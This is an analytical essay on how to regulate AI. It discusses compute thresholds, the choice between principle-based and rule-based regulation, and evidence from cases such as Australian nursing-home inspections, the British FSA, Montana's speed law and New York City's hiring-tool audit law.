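The weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep learning to build more capable models with less compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures on its models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones could still have used more, since the statement covers only most of the models.

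This matters more in California than in the EU. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold, but it is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer, so Anthropic may well keep its company-wide duties, but the duties triggered by releasing a new frontier model would not apply to the smaller model. A competitor that reached the same capabilities without ever training a model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under the law.

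The European threshold has the same problem, but later. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, just above the threshold, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below it. A fixed threshold can also cover an inefficient model while missing a more capable one trained with less compute. backslashN describes a similar problem for international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters.

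### Alternatives to a fixed number

Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly. The Commission can already adjust the EU threshold without new legislation, while California's legislature would have to amend its statute. But each reduction also brings additional ordinary models from smaller developers under the rules, and choosing the right number means guessing at efficiency gains that companies mostly keep secret.

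Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect efficiency gains that compute does not. However, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. This is a serious weakness in a legal threshold, because a company could stay within the limit and still improve its model in the later stage.

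Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and a statute could in principle set a threshold score on it. But a score is available only after training, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to draw out its model's full capabilities during testing. The tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

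Regulators could also assess companies instead of models. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the total compute that a company spends on improving capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Their aim is to slow development, but the same measure could decide which companies have safety duties, and a company could not avoid those duties by splitting its work among several smaller models. Sorting a company's activities would be difficult, however, because experiments meant to make a model safer can also make it more useful.

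Compute still seems the best first filter, because it is the only one of these measures that a developer knows in advance and an outsider can check, but it works badly as the only filter. The EU's rules account for this by letting a provider argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. California's definition includes no power to designate models below its threshold. But the Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it, and a developer that stays below 10^25 has no duty to notify the Commission.

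## How principle-based and rule-based regulation differ

Whether a norm can be enforced does not depend on how specific it is. The EU's compute threshold is a rule, while the Commission's power to designate a smaller model depends on judgement, but both are binding law.

### How specific and how binding

Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, distinguishes a norm's legal status from its wording, which can be vague or precise, simple or complex. Almost any combination is possible, so both general and specific norms can be binding or voluntary:

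| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Article 5 of the EU's data protection regulation: process personal data fairly | Colorado's new act: explain the system's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days |
| Voluntary | The OECD's principles: respect fairness and privacy | An American biosafety manual: where a laboratory should put its sinks |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, to collect it only for specified purposes, and to keep it accurate and secure. They may not collect more data than they need, or keep it in a form that identifies people for longer than necessary. They must also be able to show that they comply.

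Article 5 doesn't set how many months a retailer may keep a rejected applicant's CV. The retailer has to choose a period and justify it, and a data protection authority can disagree. Under Article 83, a breach of these principles can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million. The OECD's principles use similar words about privacy and fairness but carry no penalty. Article 5 already applies to the ranking tool, a year before the AI Act's more detailed duties for hiring tools begin.

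*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites a biosafety manual as an example of rule-based regulation, because it sets out containment measures for each class of dangerous microbe, down to the position of sinks for handwashing. The manual is formally advisory, though its precision makes it look like law. It binds a laboratory only if a funder or an authority makes compliance a condition.

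Regulators can also enforce a principle when no specific rule applies. Five traders at Citigroup's London office built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds. The bank then bought back €3.8 billion of them at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because nobody writing the rules had imagined them. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit. Black reports that the FSA relied only on two principles, which required firms to act with due care and manage their risks adequately.

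### Who decides what a duty means

Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference between rules and principles with driving speeds. Lawmakers who want safe motorways can set a rule that forbids anyone to drive faster than 70 miles per hour, or a principle that requires everyone to "drive at a reasonable speed". If they set the rule, they decide in advance what safe driving requires, and a camera can check compliance. If they choose the principle, each driver decides on the road, and an official decides afterwards whether the driver was right.

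The same differences appear if an authority regulates the ranking tool. The rule in this table is hypothetical and borrows the American four-fifths ratio:

| Question | Rule: "Recommend women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men" | Principle: "Rank applicants fairly" |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the duty requires? | The lawmaker | The vendor, and later the authority |
| When? | Before the vendor builds the tool | While the vendor builds it, and again if the authority investigates |
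| How does the authority judge compliance? | It calculates the ratio | It examines the vendor's tests, reasons and results |
| How much discretion does the authority have? | Little | A lot |

Most requirements fall somewhere between a pure principle and a pure rule. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the level of detail for each requirement separately, instead of calling a whole law principle-based or rule-based. In the AI Act, for example, the duty to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level is close to a pure principle, while the compute threshold is close to a pure rule.

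Firms most often complain that they learn too late how a regulator interprets a principle. A vendor that interprets "fairly" in good faith may learn years later that the authority reads it differently, whereas under a rule it would at least have known the required ratio in advance. British firms made this complaint in the 1990s, when a regulator used broad duties about suitable advice to order a review of pensions that firms had been selling for years without official objection.

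### Fit, certainty and cost

A rule is over-inclusive if it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive if it permits harmful conduct. A limit of 70 miles per hour is over-inclusive on an empty motorway and under-inclusive in thick fog. The four-fifths ratio can fail in the same ways. It would count against a retailer whose recruitment campaign had attracted many women without warehouse experience, and it would pass the vendor that reached the threshold by dropping half of the recommended men at random.

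Schuett and colleagues think principles usually avoid both faults. That is true of the wording, since "reasonable speed" covers both fog and empty roads. But an official applying those words can still misjudge a case, just as a lawmaker can set the wrong speed limit.

Rules generally give firms more certainty, but only up to a point. Black compares three ways to regulate how brokers handle customers' orders. A simple rule might require a broker to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. Compliance is easy to check, but a broker could avoid the deadline by combining small orders into a large one, and some customers would do better if the broker waited. A principle might require the broker to treat customers fairly. A more detailed rule might keep the one-day deadline but define "customer" and "order" and list the exceptions.

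A detailed rule can fit its purpose better than a simple one, but each definition creates new gaps and possible contradictions. In Black's view, certainty depends mostly on whether firms, regulators and courts understand a rule's words the same way. The four-fifths rule uses a simple fraction, for example, but an employer may need a statistician and a lawyer to apply its exceptions.

Rules can also encourage box-ticking, where a firm satisfies the wording and ignores the purpose. The vendor that drops men at random is an example, since it would comply fully and still treat applicants badly. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of companies gaming rules, but it fits less well because American law separately banned software that weakened emission controls outside the test, so Volkswagen was secretly breaking a rule.

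Principles make this kind of evasion harder and leave firms free to find better methods. But a cautious firm may do more than the principle requires, while a bolder one may do less and bet that the authority will accept it.

Specific rules also become outdated faster, as compute thresholds have. A rule might, for example, require developers to train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might make it refuse dangerous requests more reliably. The rule would have kept companies using the older method, while a duty to prevent misuse would have needed no amendment.

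Rules usually take less effort to enforce. An inspector can simply point to the required size of a fire door, but may need to explain at length what "a safe system of work" means. Black draws on the legal scholar Robert Baldwin to argue that the best wording depends partly on the firm. Negotiating over a principle works well with firms that know their duties and want to meet them, while ignorant or unwilling firms respond better to a plain instruction.

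Many laws combine rules and principles. Britain has a motorway speed limit and also an offence of driving without due care and attention, so a driver doing 68 mph in fog can be guilty while under the limit. Black recommends this combination, with detailed rules giving certainty about common situations and principles covering those the rules miss.

### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and principles as an economic problem. (Kaplow uses "standards" to mean principles, not technical standards.) Under either approach, someone has to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of this work once, in advance, when they write a rule, whereas firms and officials have to repeat it for each case under a principle. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, so they make most sense for situations that occur often.

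A simplified version of the argument fits in one formula. A rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases, N, satisfies

N > (F_rule − F_principle) / (c_principle − c_rule)

Here F is the cost of writing the norm, and c is the cost of applying it to one case, including what the firm spends on advice and the authority spends on checking. Suppose a rule for hiring tools costs €1,000,000 to write and €2,000 to apply to each tool, while a principle costs €100,000 to write and €20,000 to apply. The rule costs €900,000 more to write but saves €18,000 per case, so the two break even at 50 cases, at €1.1 million each. With 10 cases, the principle is cheaper, at €300,000 compared with €1,020,000 for the rule. With 1,000 cases, the rule is cheaper, at €3 million compared with €20.1 million for the principle.

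This assumes that the rule never changes and always gives the right answer. If lawmakers have to rewrite it every year for ten years at full cost, they spend €10 million on writing, and the break-even point rises to 550 cases over the decade.

Suppose also that each wrong result does €100,000 of harm, and that the rule is wrong in 10% of cases and the principle in 2%. Mistakes then add an average of €10,000 per case under the rule and €2,000 under the principle.

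| Assumption | Writing the rule | Each case under the rule | Each case under the principle | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rule, no mistakes | €1,000,000 | €2,000 | €20,000 | 50 cases |
| Rule rewritten every year for ten years | €10,000,000 | €2,000 | €20,000 | 550 cases |
| Rule wrong in 10% of cases, principle in 2% | €1,000,000 | €12,000 | €22,000 | 90 cases |
| Rule wrong in 20% of cases, principle in 2% | €1,000,000 | €22,000 | €22,000 | None |

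In the last row, the rule saves nothing on any case, so it never recovers the extra cost of writing it. If it were wrong even more often, each additional case would make it a worse choice. A rule that fits badly is a different problem from one that becomes outdated, because more cases can justify the cost of rewriting an outdated rule but cannot justify a rule that does more harm per case than it saves.

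The formula yields different results for hiring tools and frontier models. If authorities check 300 hiring tools a year, they will have 3,000 cases in a decade, enough to justify a rule even if they have to rewrite it annually. If five frontier developers each release four models a year, there will be only 200 cases over the same period, enough to justify a stable rule but not one that needs rewriting every year. So the case for principles for frontier models depends heavily on how quickly the technology changes.

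A legislature pays for writing the norm, while firms pay much of the cost of applying it. A legislature short of time may therefore choose a principle even when a rule would cost less in total. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A small vendor that cannot afford €20,000 of legal advice may guess what "fairly" means.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how complicated the law is. A lawmaker can fix a very complicated formula in advance, and a judge can apply a principle afterwards by looking at one or two facts. Replacing a long rule with a short principle may therefore shorten the statute without simplifying anyone's decision.

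Applying a principle can also become cheaper with experience, because firms learn from earlier decisions what the authority expects. If the first 20 cases cost €20,000 each and later ones cost €5,000, the break-even point rises from 50 cases to 200. But the later cases are cheaper because firms and officials have started to treat the earlier decisions as rules.

### How guidance turns principles back into rules

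In the 2000s the FSA was the best-known advocate of principle-based regulation. It had eleven broad principles, including one that required firms to treat customers fairly, but its handbook still ran to several thousand pages in 2008. Black uses the FSA's experience to describe seven paradoxes of principle-based regulation, several of which explain why detailed rules keep returning.

General words can acquire precise meanings that appear nowhere in the text. The London Stock Exchange's junior market had no written rule about what share of a company its owners had to offer to the public, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. Advisers in that market knew this figure, which nobody could have learned from the rules alone.

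The FSA also tried to explain what fair treatment meant through six published goals, case studies, examples of good and poor practice, and speeches by its officials. Compliance staff and lawyers searched each speech for hints of a change in approach. The explanations were scattered over so many documents that a principle managers could understand in one sentence became harder to follow than a rulebook.

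Firms have good reasons to treat such guidance as binding. Under the FSA's system of confirmed guidance, a trade association could write advice on applying a principle and the FSA could endorse it. A firm that followed the advice could use this as a defence. The FSA promised not to treat departing from the advice as a breach, but a firm that did so lost the defence and could only try to persuade the regulator that its own approach complied, so most firms would probably follow the advice.

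Consultants can have a similar effect by selling much the same compliance system to many firms, so a principle meant to allow variety may produce uniformity. Black mentions anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which financial firms bought ever more expensive systems to demonstrate fair treatment, but notes that nobody had yet studied in detail how firms put the initiative into practice.

The same thing could easily happen with hiring tools. An authority that enforces the principle "rank applicants fairly" might praise a vendor in a case study for keeping its selection ratio above 0.8. Other vendors would copy the figure, consultants would build it into their software, and inspectors would start asking about any tool that fell below it. The ratio would work as a rule, although no legislature had debated it. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI could become rules in the same way.

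This has some advantages. An authority can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and a vendor with a good reason can still argue for a different measure. But guidance brings back the problems of rules, including box-ticking, and is often issued without the public debate that a statute gets.

Enforcement affects how quickly a principle turns into detailed rules. Firms stop taking a principle seriously if the regulator never punishes anyone, but they demand exact instructions to protect themselves if it punishes every honest misreading. Black therefore favours a regulator that negotiates first and raises penalties only for firms that still fail to comply. The regulator needs political support to do this, because a firm fined under a vague principle will complain that the regulator invented the offence.

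Principles also demand a lot from firms' compliance officers, who have to exercise judgement instead of working through a checklist. This strengthens compliance departments that already have influence and overloads weak ones. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 30% of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle.

Principles should encourage firms to ask what is right, but because a firm might misread them, its managers start to treat a wrong reading as one more risk to manage. They may then consider breaking the law as an option, comparing the expected fine with the cost of complying.

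The last paradox is that principle-based regulation can build trust between firms and the regulator, but needs some of that trust from the start. Firms will use their judgement openly only if they trust the regulator to be predictable, and the regulator will let them do so only if it trusts them to pursue its goals.

Many of the same problems occur under detailed rules, so Black doesn't conclude that such rules are better. How a regulator behaves can matter more than how its rules are worded. When British Columbia's securities regulator failed to get a principle-based law into force, it changed how it supervised firms under the existing rules. According to one scholar's analysis, the accounting provisions relevant to the collapse of the energy company Enron were almost identical in Britain and the United States, although people described the British system as principle-based and the American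 one as rule-based.

The paradoxes carefully describe what can go wrong, with examples mostly from one regulator in one industry. They don't show how often each problem occurs or whether customers fared better under principles. According to *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010), the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principle-based regulation, although detailed rules did little better.

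### Principles first for frontier AI

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and move towards rules as good practices emerge. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how companies interpret the principles, and governments would urgently hire people able to do this monitoring. Schuett and colleagues limit the proposal to frontier developers and favour a lighter approach for the vast majority of AI systems.

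Under close oversight, a developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the company's offices. Outside experts would test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether the company had followed its own safety policies. Regulators would also need the power to correct practices they found inadequate.

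On this view, how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much firms need certainty, and how far firms' interests match the public's. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should add the detail. The best choice is whichever has the expertise, can update the text quickly, and has suitable incentives.

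The choice between principles and rules therefore depends on the requirement. Lawmakers could already list the types of information that developers must report about their models. Schuett and colleagues would keep even voluntary technical standards for preventing misuse fairly general. A standard could set a goal, such as how well a model must resist attempts to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, without naming the technique a developer must use.

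The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- experts do not yet understand the risks well, and the risks change quickly
- many safety practices are immature
- frontier developers are in the best position to improve those practices
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest
- regulators lack expertise and information
- regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules
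- frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty

Events in 2025 and 2026 support the first assumption. METR found that some capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so a rule that named particular tests and passing scores would probably have needed repeated revision. Kaplow's argument favours principles in this situation.

The second assumption still holds for testing but less well for disclosure. California's SB 53 made some disclosures legally required in 2025, which fits the suggestion that reporting was ready for rules.

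The idea that developers are best placed to improve safety practices also has some support. For example, OpenAI proposed basing common limits on pretraining loss, and Anthropic criticized the proposal in detail. Outsiders would have struggled to contribute as much because they lack the companies' data. But METR's work shows that independent groups can develop important methods when they have access to models.

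In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could, under certain conditions, adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition can therefore weaken a company's precautions even when its staff take the risk seriously.

It is less clear whether bad incentives favour principles or rules. They are a reason not to let companies interpret their own duties, but companies with bad incentives will also look for loopholes in rules. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the assumption that companies have bad incentives mainly to argue for close oversight.

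Regulators still depend on companies for information. For instance, the public knows how much compute Anthropic's recent models used only because the company chose to publish figures. Recent European experience only partly supports the idea that assessing compliance is easier than writing rules. The delay to the AI Act's technical standards suggests that detailed requirements are hard to write, but many of the authorities meant to check compliance were late too. Those delays concerned systems such as hiring tools, and frontier models are probably harder to assess.

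The assumption about legal uncertainty looks weakest. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues could describe the frontier as a handful of companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company much smaller than OpenAI, released R1, which came close to OpenAI's leading reasoning model on several tests. As training becomes more efficient, more companies of DeepSeek's size could reach the frontier, and some will have the small compliance departments that Black expects principles to overload.

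Schuett and colleagues accept that a system with more rules might be better if several of the assumptions failed. Lawmakers could specify permitted training methods, ban particular capabilities or limit the compute used for a model. American nuclear regulation began with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The proposal for AI is to start with principles and move towards rules. One reason for the difference is that the American military developed nuclear technology first, so early regulators knew more than the industry did, whereas most AI expertise is in companies.

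The hardest part of the proposal is its timing. Regulators must be able to judge from the first day whether a company has interpreted a principle properly, but the proposal assumes that they do not yet have enough expertise and will need time to acquire it. Lawmakers could also adopt the general duty and leave out the expensive oversight. A frontier developer would then decide for itself what counts as acceptable risk, much as the vendor of the ranking tool does at first under Article 9, but a mistake could do far more harm.

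## What happened where principles and rules were tried

There is little systematic evidence on whether principles or rules work better in practice. Decker (2018), in a research paper for the UK government, found few studies that compared them. Pure examples of either are rare, because regulators usually attach guidance to their principles and exceptions to their rules. The existing evidence comes from a handful of cases, several of them outside AI.

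### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) found signs that inspectors apply vague standards more consistently than precise ones. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, which governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated. One called for a homelike environment, and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and with state rules included, most inspectors had over a thousand to check. Braithwaite and Braithwaite at first shared the general view that the Australian standards were too vague to enforce.

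To test consistency, Braithwaite and Braithwaite sent an experienced nurse into each of about 50 Australian homes at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team separately rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, then compared their ratings. For the United States, they relied on earlier studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

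| Place | Inspections compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | About 50 homes, nurse and team at the same time | 88% on "homelike environment"; reliability of 0.93 on the total score, where 1 is perfect |
| Wisconsin | 20 homes, state and federal teams about a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 problems |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 homes, two teams at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the problems |
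| Tennessee | 21 homes, two state teams a day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

These percentages measure different things. The Australian figure counts all agreement, including agreement that a home met a standard, while the American ones count only problems. If two inspectors each fail a home on 5 of 31 standards, and 3 of those are the same, they agree on 27 standards (87%) but on only 3 of the 7 problems that either found (43%).

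This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the Australian homes in the study failed 13 standards on average. Two inspectors who each failed a home on 13 standards, with 11 in common, would also agree on 27 of the 31. They would share 11 of the 15 problems that either of them found, or 73%, which is well above the American results.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors could not check a thousand requirements, so they formed a general view of what was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. Two inspectors who saw the same problem could cite different regulations, or one could cite three and the other none. One inspector said they repeatedly used about 10% of the state regulations and never used most of the others. Lawmakers had meant the long list of regulations to limit inspectors' discretion, but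 it gave inspectors more.

Managers could also game precise measures, for example by wheeling sleeping residents into the room when inspectors counted how many attended activities. Australian teams, by contrast, could discuss all 31 standards one by one and ask residents whether they liked the food. The standards were vaguely worded but had acquired a shared meaning, since 93% of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on them.

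Inspectors can agree with each other and still miss the same problems. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors reliably missed such errors. The Australian study covered only two states and compared inspectors within each state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states. They acknowledged that all the studies were small and flawed and that their conclusion might be wrong. The case is good evidence that adding rules can make enforcement less consistent, but weaker evidence that residents were better off under principles.

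### British finance before and after the crisis

Britain's FSA was relying heavily on its broad principles when depositors queued to withdraw their money from the bank Northern Rock in September 2007. In an internal review the following March, the FSA found that it had assigned too few staff to the bank and had not engaged with it closely enough. In 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

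However, the crisis was not a clean test of principles. International rules on bank capital were already very detailed, and the United States had a severe crisis despite its longer rulebooks. The failures at Northern Rock were mostly failures of supervision, which could have happened under either principles or rules.

Afterwards the FSA kept its principles but supervised firms more closely and punished them more heavily. Its annual fines rose from about £5 million in 2007 to more than £300 million in 2012. Most of the 2012 total came from Barclays and UBS, for manipulating LIBOR, an interest rate used worldwide to price loans. Submitting figures for LIBOR was not yet a regulated activity, and no rule prohibited the conduct. As in the Citigroup case, the FSA relied on principles instead, including a duty to observe proper standards of market conduct. But traders had already been manipulating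 the rate for years, so the principle had not deterred them.

The FSA's successor for consumer protection, the Financial Conduct Authority, returned to principles with the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale. A firm must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It must also act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed requirements cover products, price and value, customer understanding, and support. The regulator also published more than a hundred pages of guidance, so the Duty is a hybrid of the kind Decker describes.

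Firms must also monitor whether customers get good outcomes. Such data mattered in early 2024, when the regulator persuaded insurers with about 80% of the market to pause sales of guaranteed asset protection, which covers the drop in a car's value if it is written off. Insurers were paying out only 6% of premiums in claims, a figure that made the vague phrase "fair value" easy to apply. Insurers already had a fair-value duty before 2023, though, so the case is weak evidence of what the Consumer Duty has changed.

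### Montana's speed law

Schuett and colleagues' example of a principle, "drive at a reasonable speed", was once close to the law in Montana. After the federal government dropped its national speed limit in 1995, the state had no numeric daytime limit for cars. Drivers had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. In 1996 a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour on a dry road in daylight.

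In *State v. Stanko* (1998), Montana's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that this part of the law was too vague for a criminal offence. Neither the officer nor the state's lawyer could name the highest lawful speed on that stretch of road, so a driver could hardly have known it. The court also objected that the law left each officer to decide what counted as a crime. The legislature set numerical limits in 1999.

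The court ruled on whether the law gave drivers fair warning, not on whether it made roads safer. Many other American states still require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, but they also set a numerical limit. A bank bound by a financial principle is in a different position from Stanko because it can ask its lawyers and its regulator what the principle means before it acts. A small company that sells hiring software and has no legal staff is closer to Stanko's position, so a vague duty is harder to defend if the penalties are severe and nobody publishes guidance.

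### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City tried a specific rule on the kind of system the retailer uses. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications it will assess. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

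The city's rules require auditors of tools that select people to calculate the same ratio of selection rates as in the four-fifths test. For tools that score people, auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median. They do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The calculation for scores can miss disparities in who gets an interview, which is what matters to applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retailer, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.92. But if the retailer interviews only the top 200, and these are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

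The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination law would still apply. By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

New York City's law applies to a hiring tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A retailer could give the tool's score 30% of the weight and two other criteria 35% each, and argue that it needs no audit. If its recruiters never open low-ranked applications, the retailer is arguably relying on the score alone, but nobody outside the company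 can see this.

### What researchers found in New York

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

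The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit cannot count as a breach because outsiders don't know whether the employer needed one. They acknowledge that their sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and that the students could not see notices that employers sent only after someone had applied.

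Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test, but employers may have published selectively. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reported that many tools on the market fail the test and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because the city's fines start at no more than $500 and rise to at most $1,500 a day for continued use, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant win a much larger sum in a discrimination case.

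For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but they published their data and code for others to check.

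Even audits that followed the law had serious faults. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, even if little or none of it comes from that employer. Some auditors used invented test data, and in one case a random number generator supplied the applicants' scores. In 83% of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants.

Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool selects half of the white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.9. If another 50 applicants gave no race and all of them were Black, the true ratio could range from 0.6, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios they could test might be below 0.8. The share fell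 to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

### Whether the wording or the enforcement failed

The city's enforcement was weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors phoned the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

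That review could not have found the most important breaches, which were by companies that had published no audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published one. Their firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account is consistent with DLA Piper's.

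The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding breaches without them.

Better enforcement would have helped, since the Comptroller's staff found potential breaches by reading documents the department already had. It might also have reduced null compliance, because that term describes what the public can know, and an inspector who could interview recruiters and watch them use the tool could work out how much weight they give the score. Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

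But even perfect enforcement would not fix two faults in the law's wording. Employers could still escape the law by changing the weight they give a score, and those that complied could still use a tool with a very low ratio. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. The European Commission takes a similar approach, treating the ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters make every final decision. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum ratio, though they accept that any number would be somewhat arbitrary.

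So the law is only partly a test of specific rules. It defines the calculation exactly, but employers use a vague standard to decide for themselves whether they have to do it. The calculation also depends on federal policy, because the law uses the race and sex categories that employers must report to the federal government. If that reporting ended, the city might have to define the categories itself.

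### The UK's five principles for AI

In a white paper of March 2023, the British government set out five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked existing regulators to interpret the principles within their own fields, publish guidance and coordinate with one another. It did not create an AI regulator or put the principles into law, but it planned to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to them after a trial period.

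In February 2024 the British government asked major regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. It also offered £10 million to build up their expertise, a small sum to divide among regulators of medicine, finance, broadcasting and other fields. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Two years later Britain still relied on its existing regulators, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which covers events up to 15 August 2026.

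The approach has had some results in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

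Unlike the students in New York, these auditors could look inside the companies. But the suppliers had volunteered, so the worst ones may not have taken part. The office's authority came from data protection law, which already requires fairness and allows large fines, and not from the five principles. The audits therefore show that an existing regulator with binding principles can supervise hiring tools, but they provide little evidence of what the 2023 principles added.

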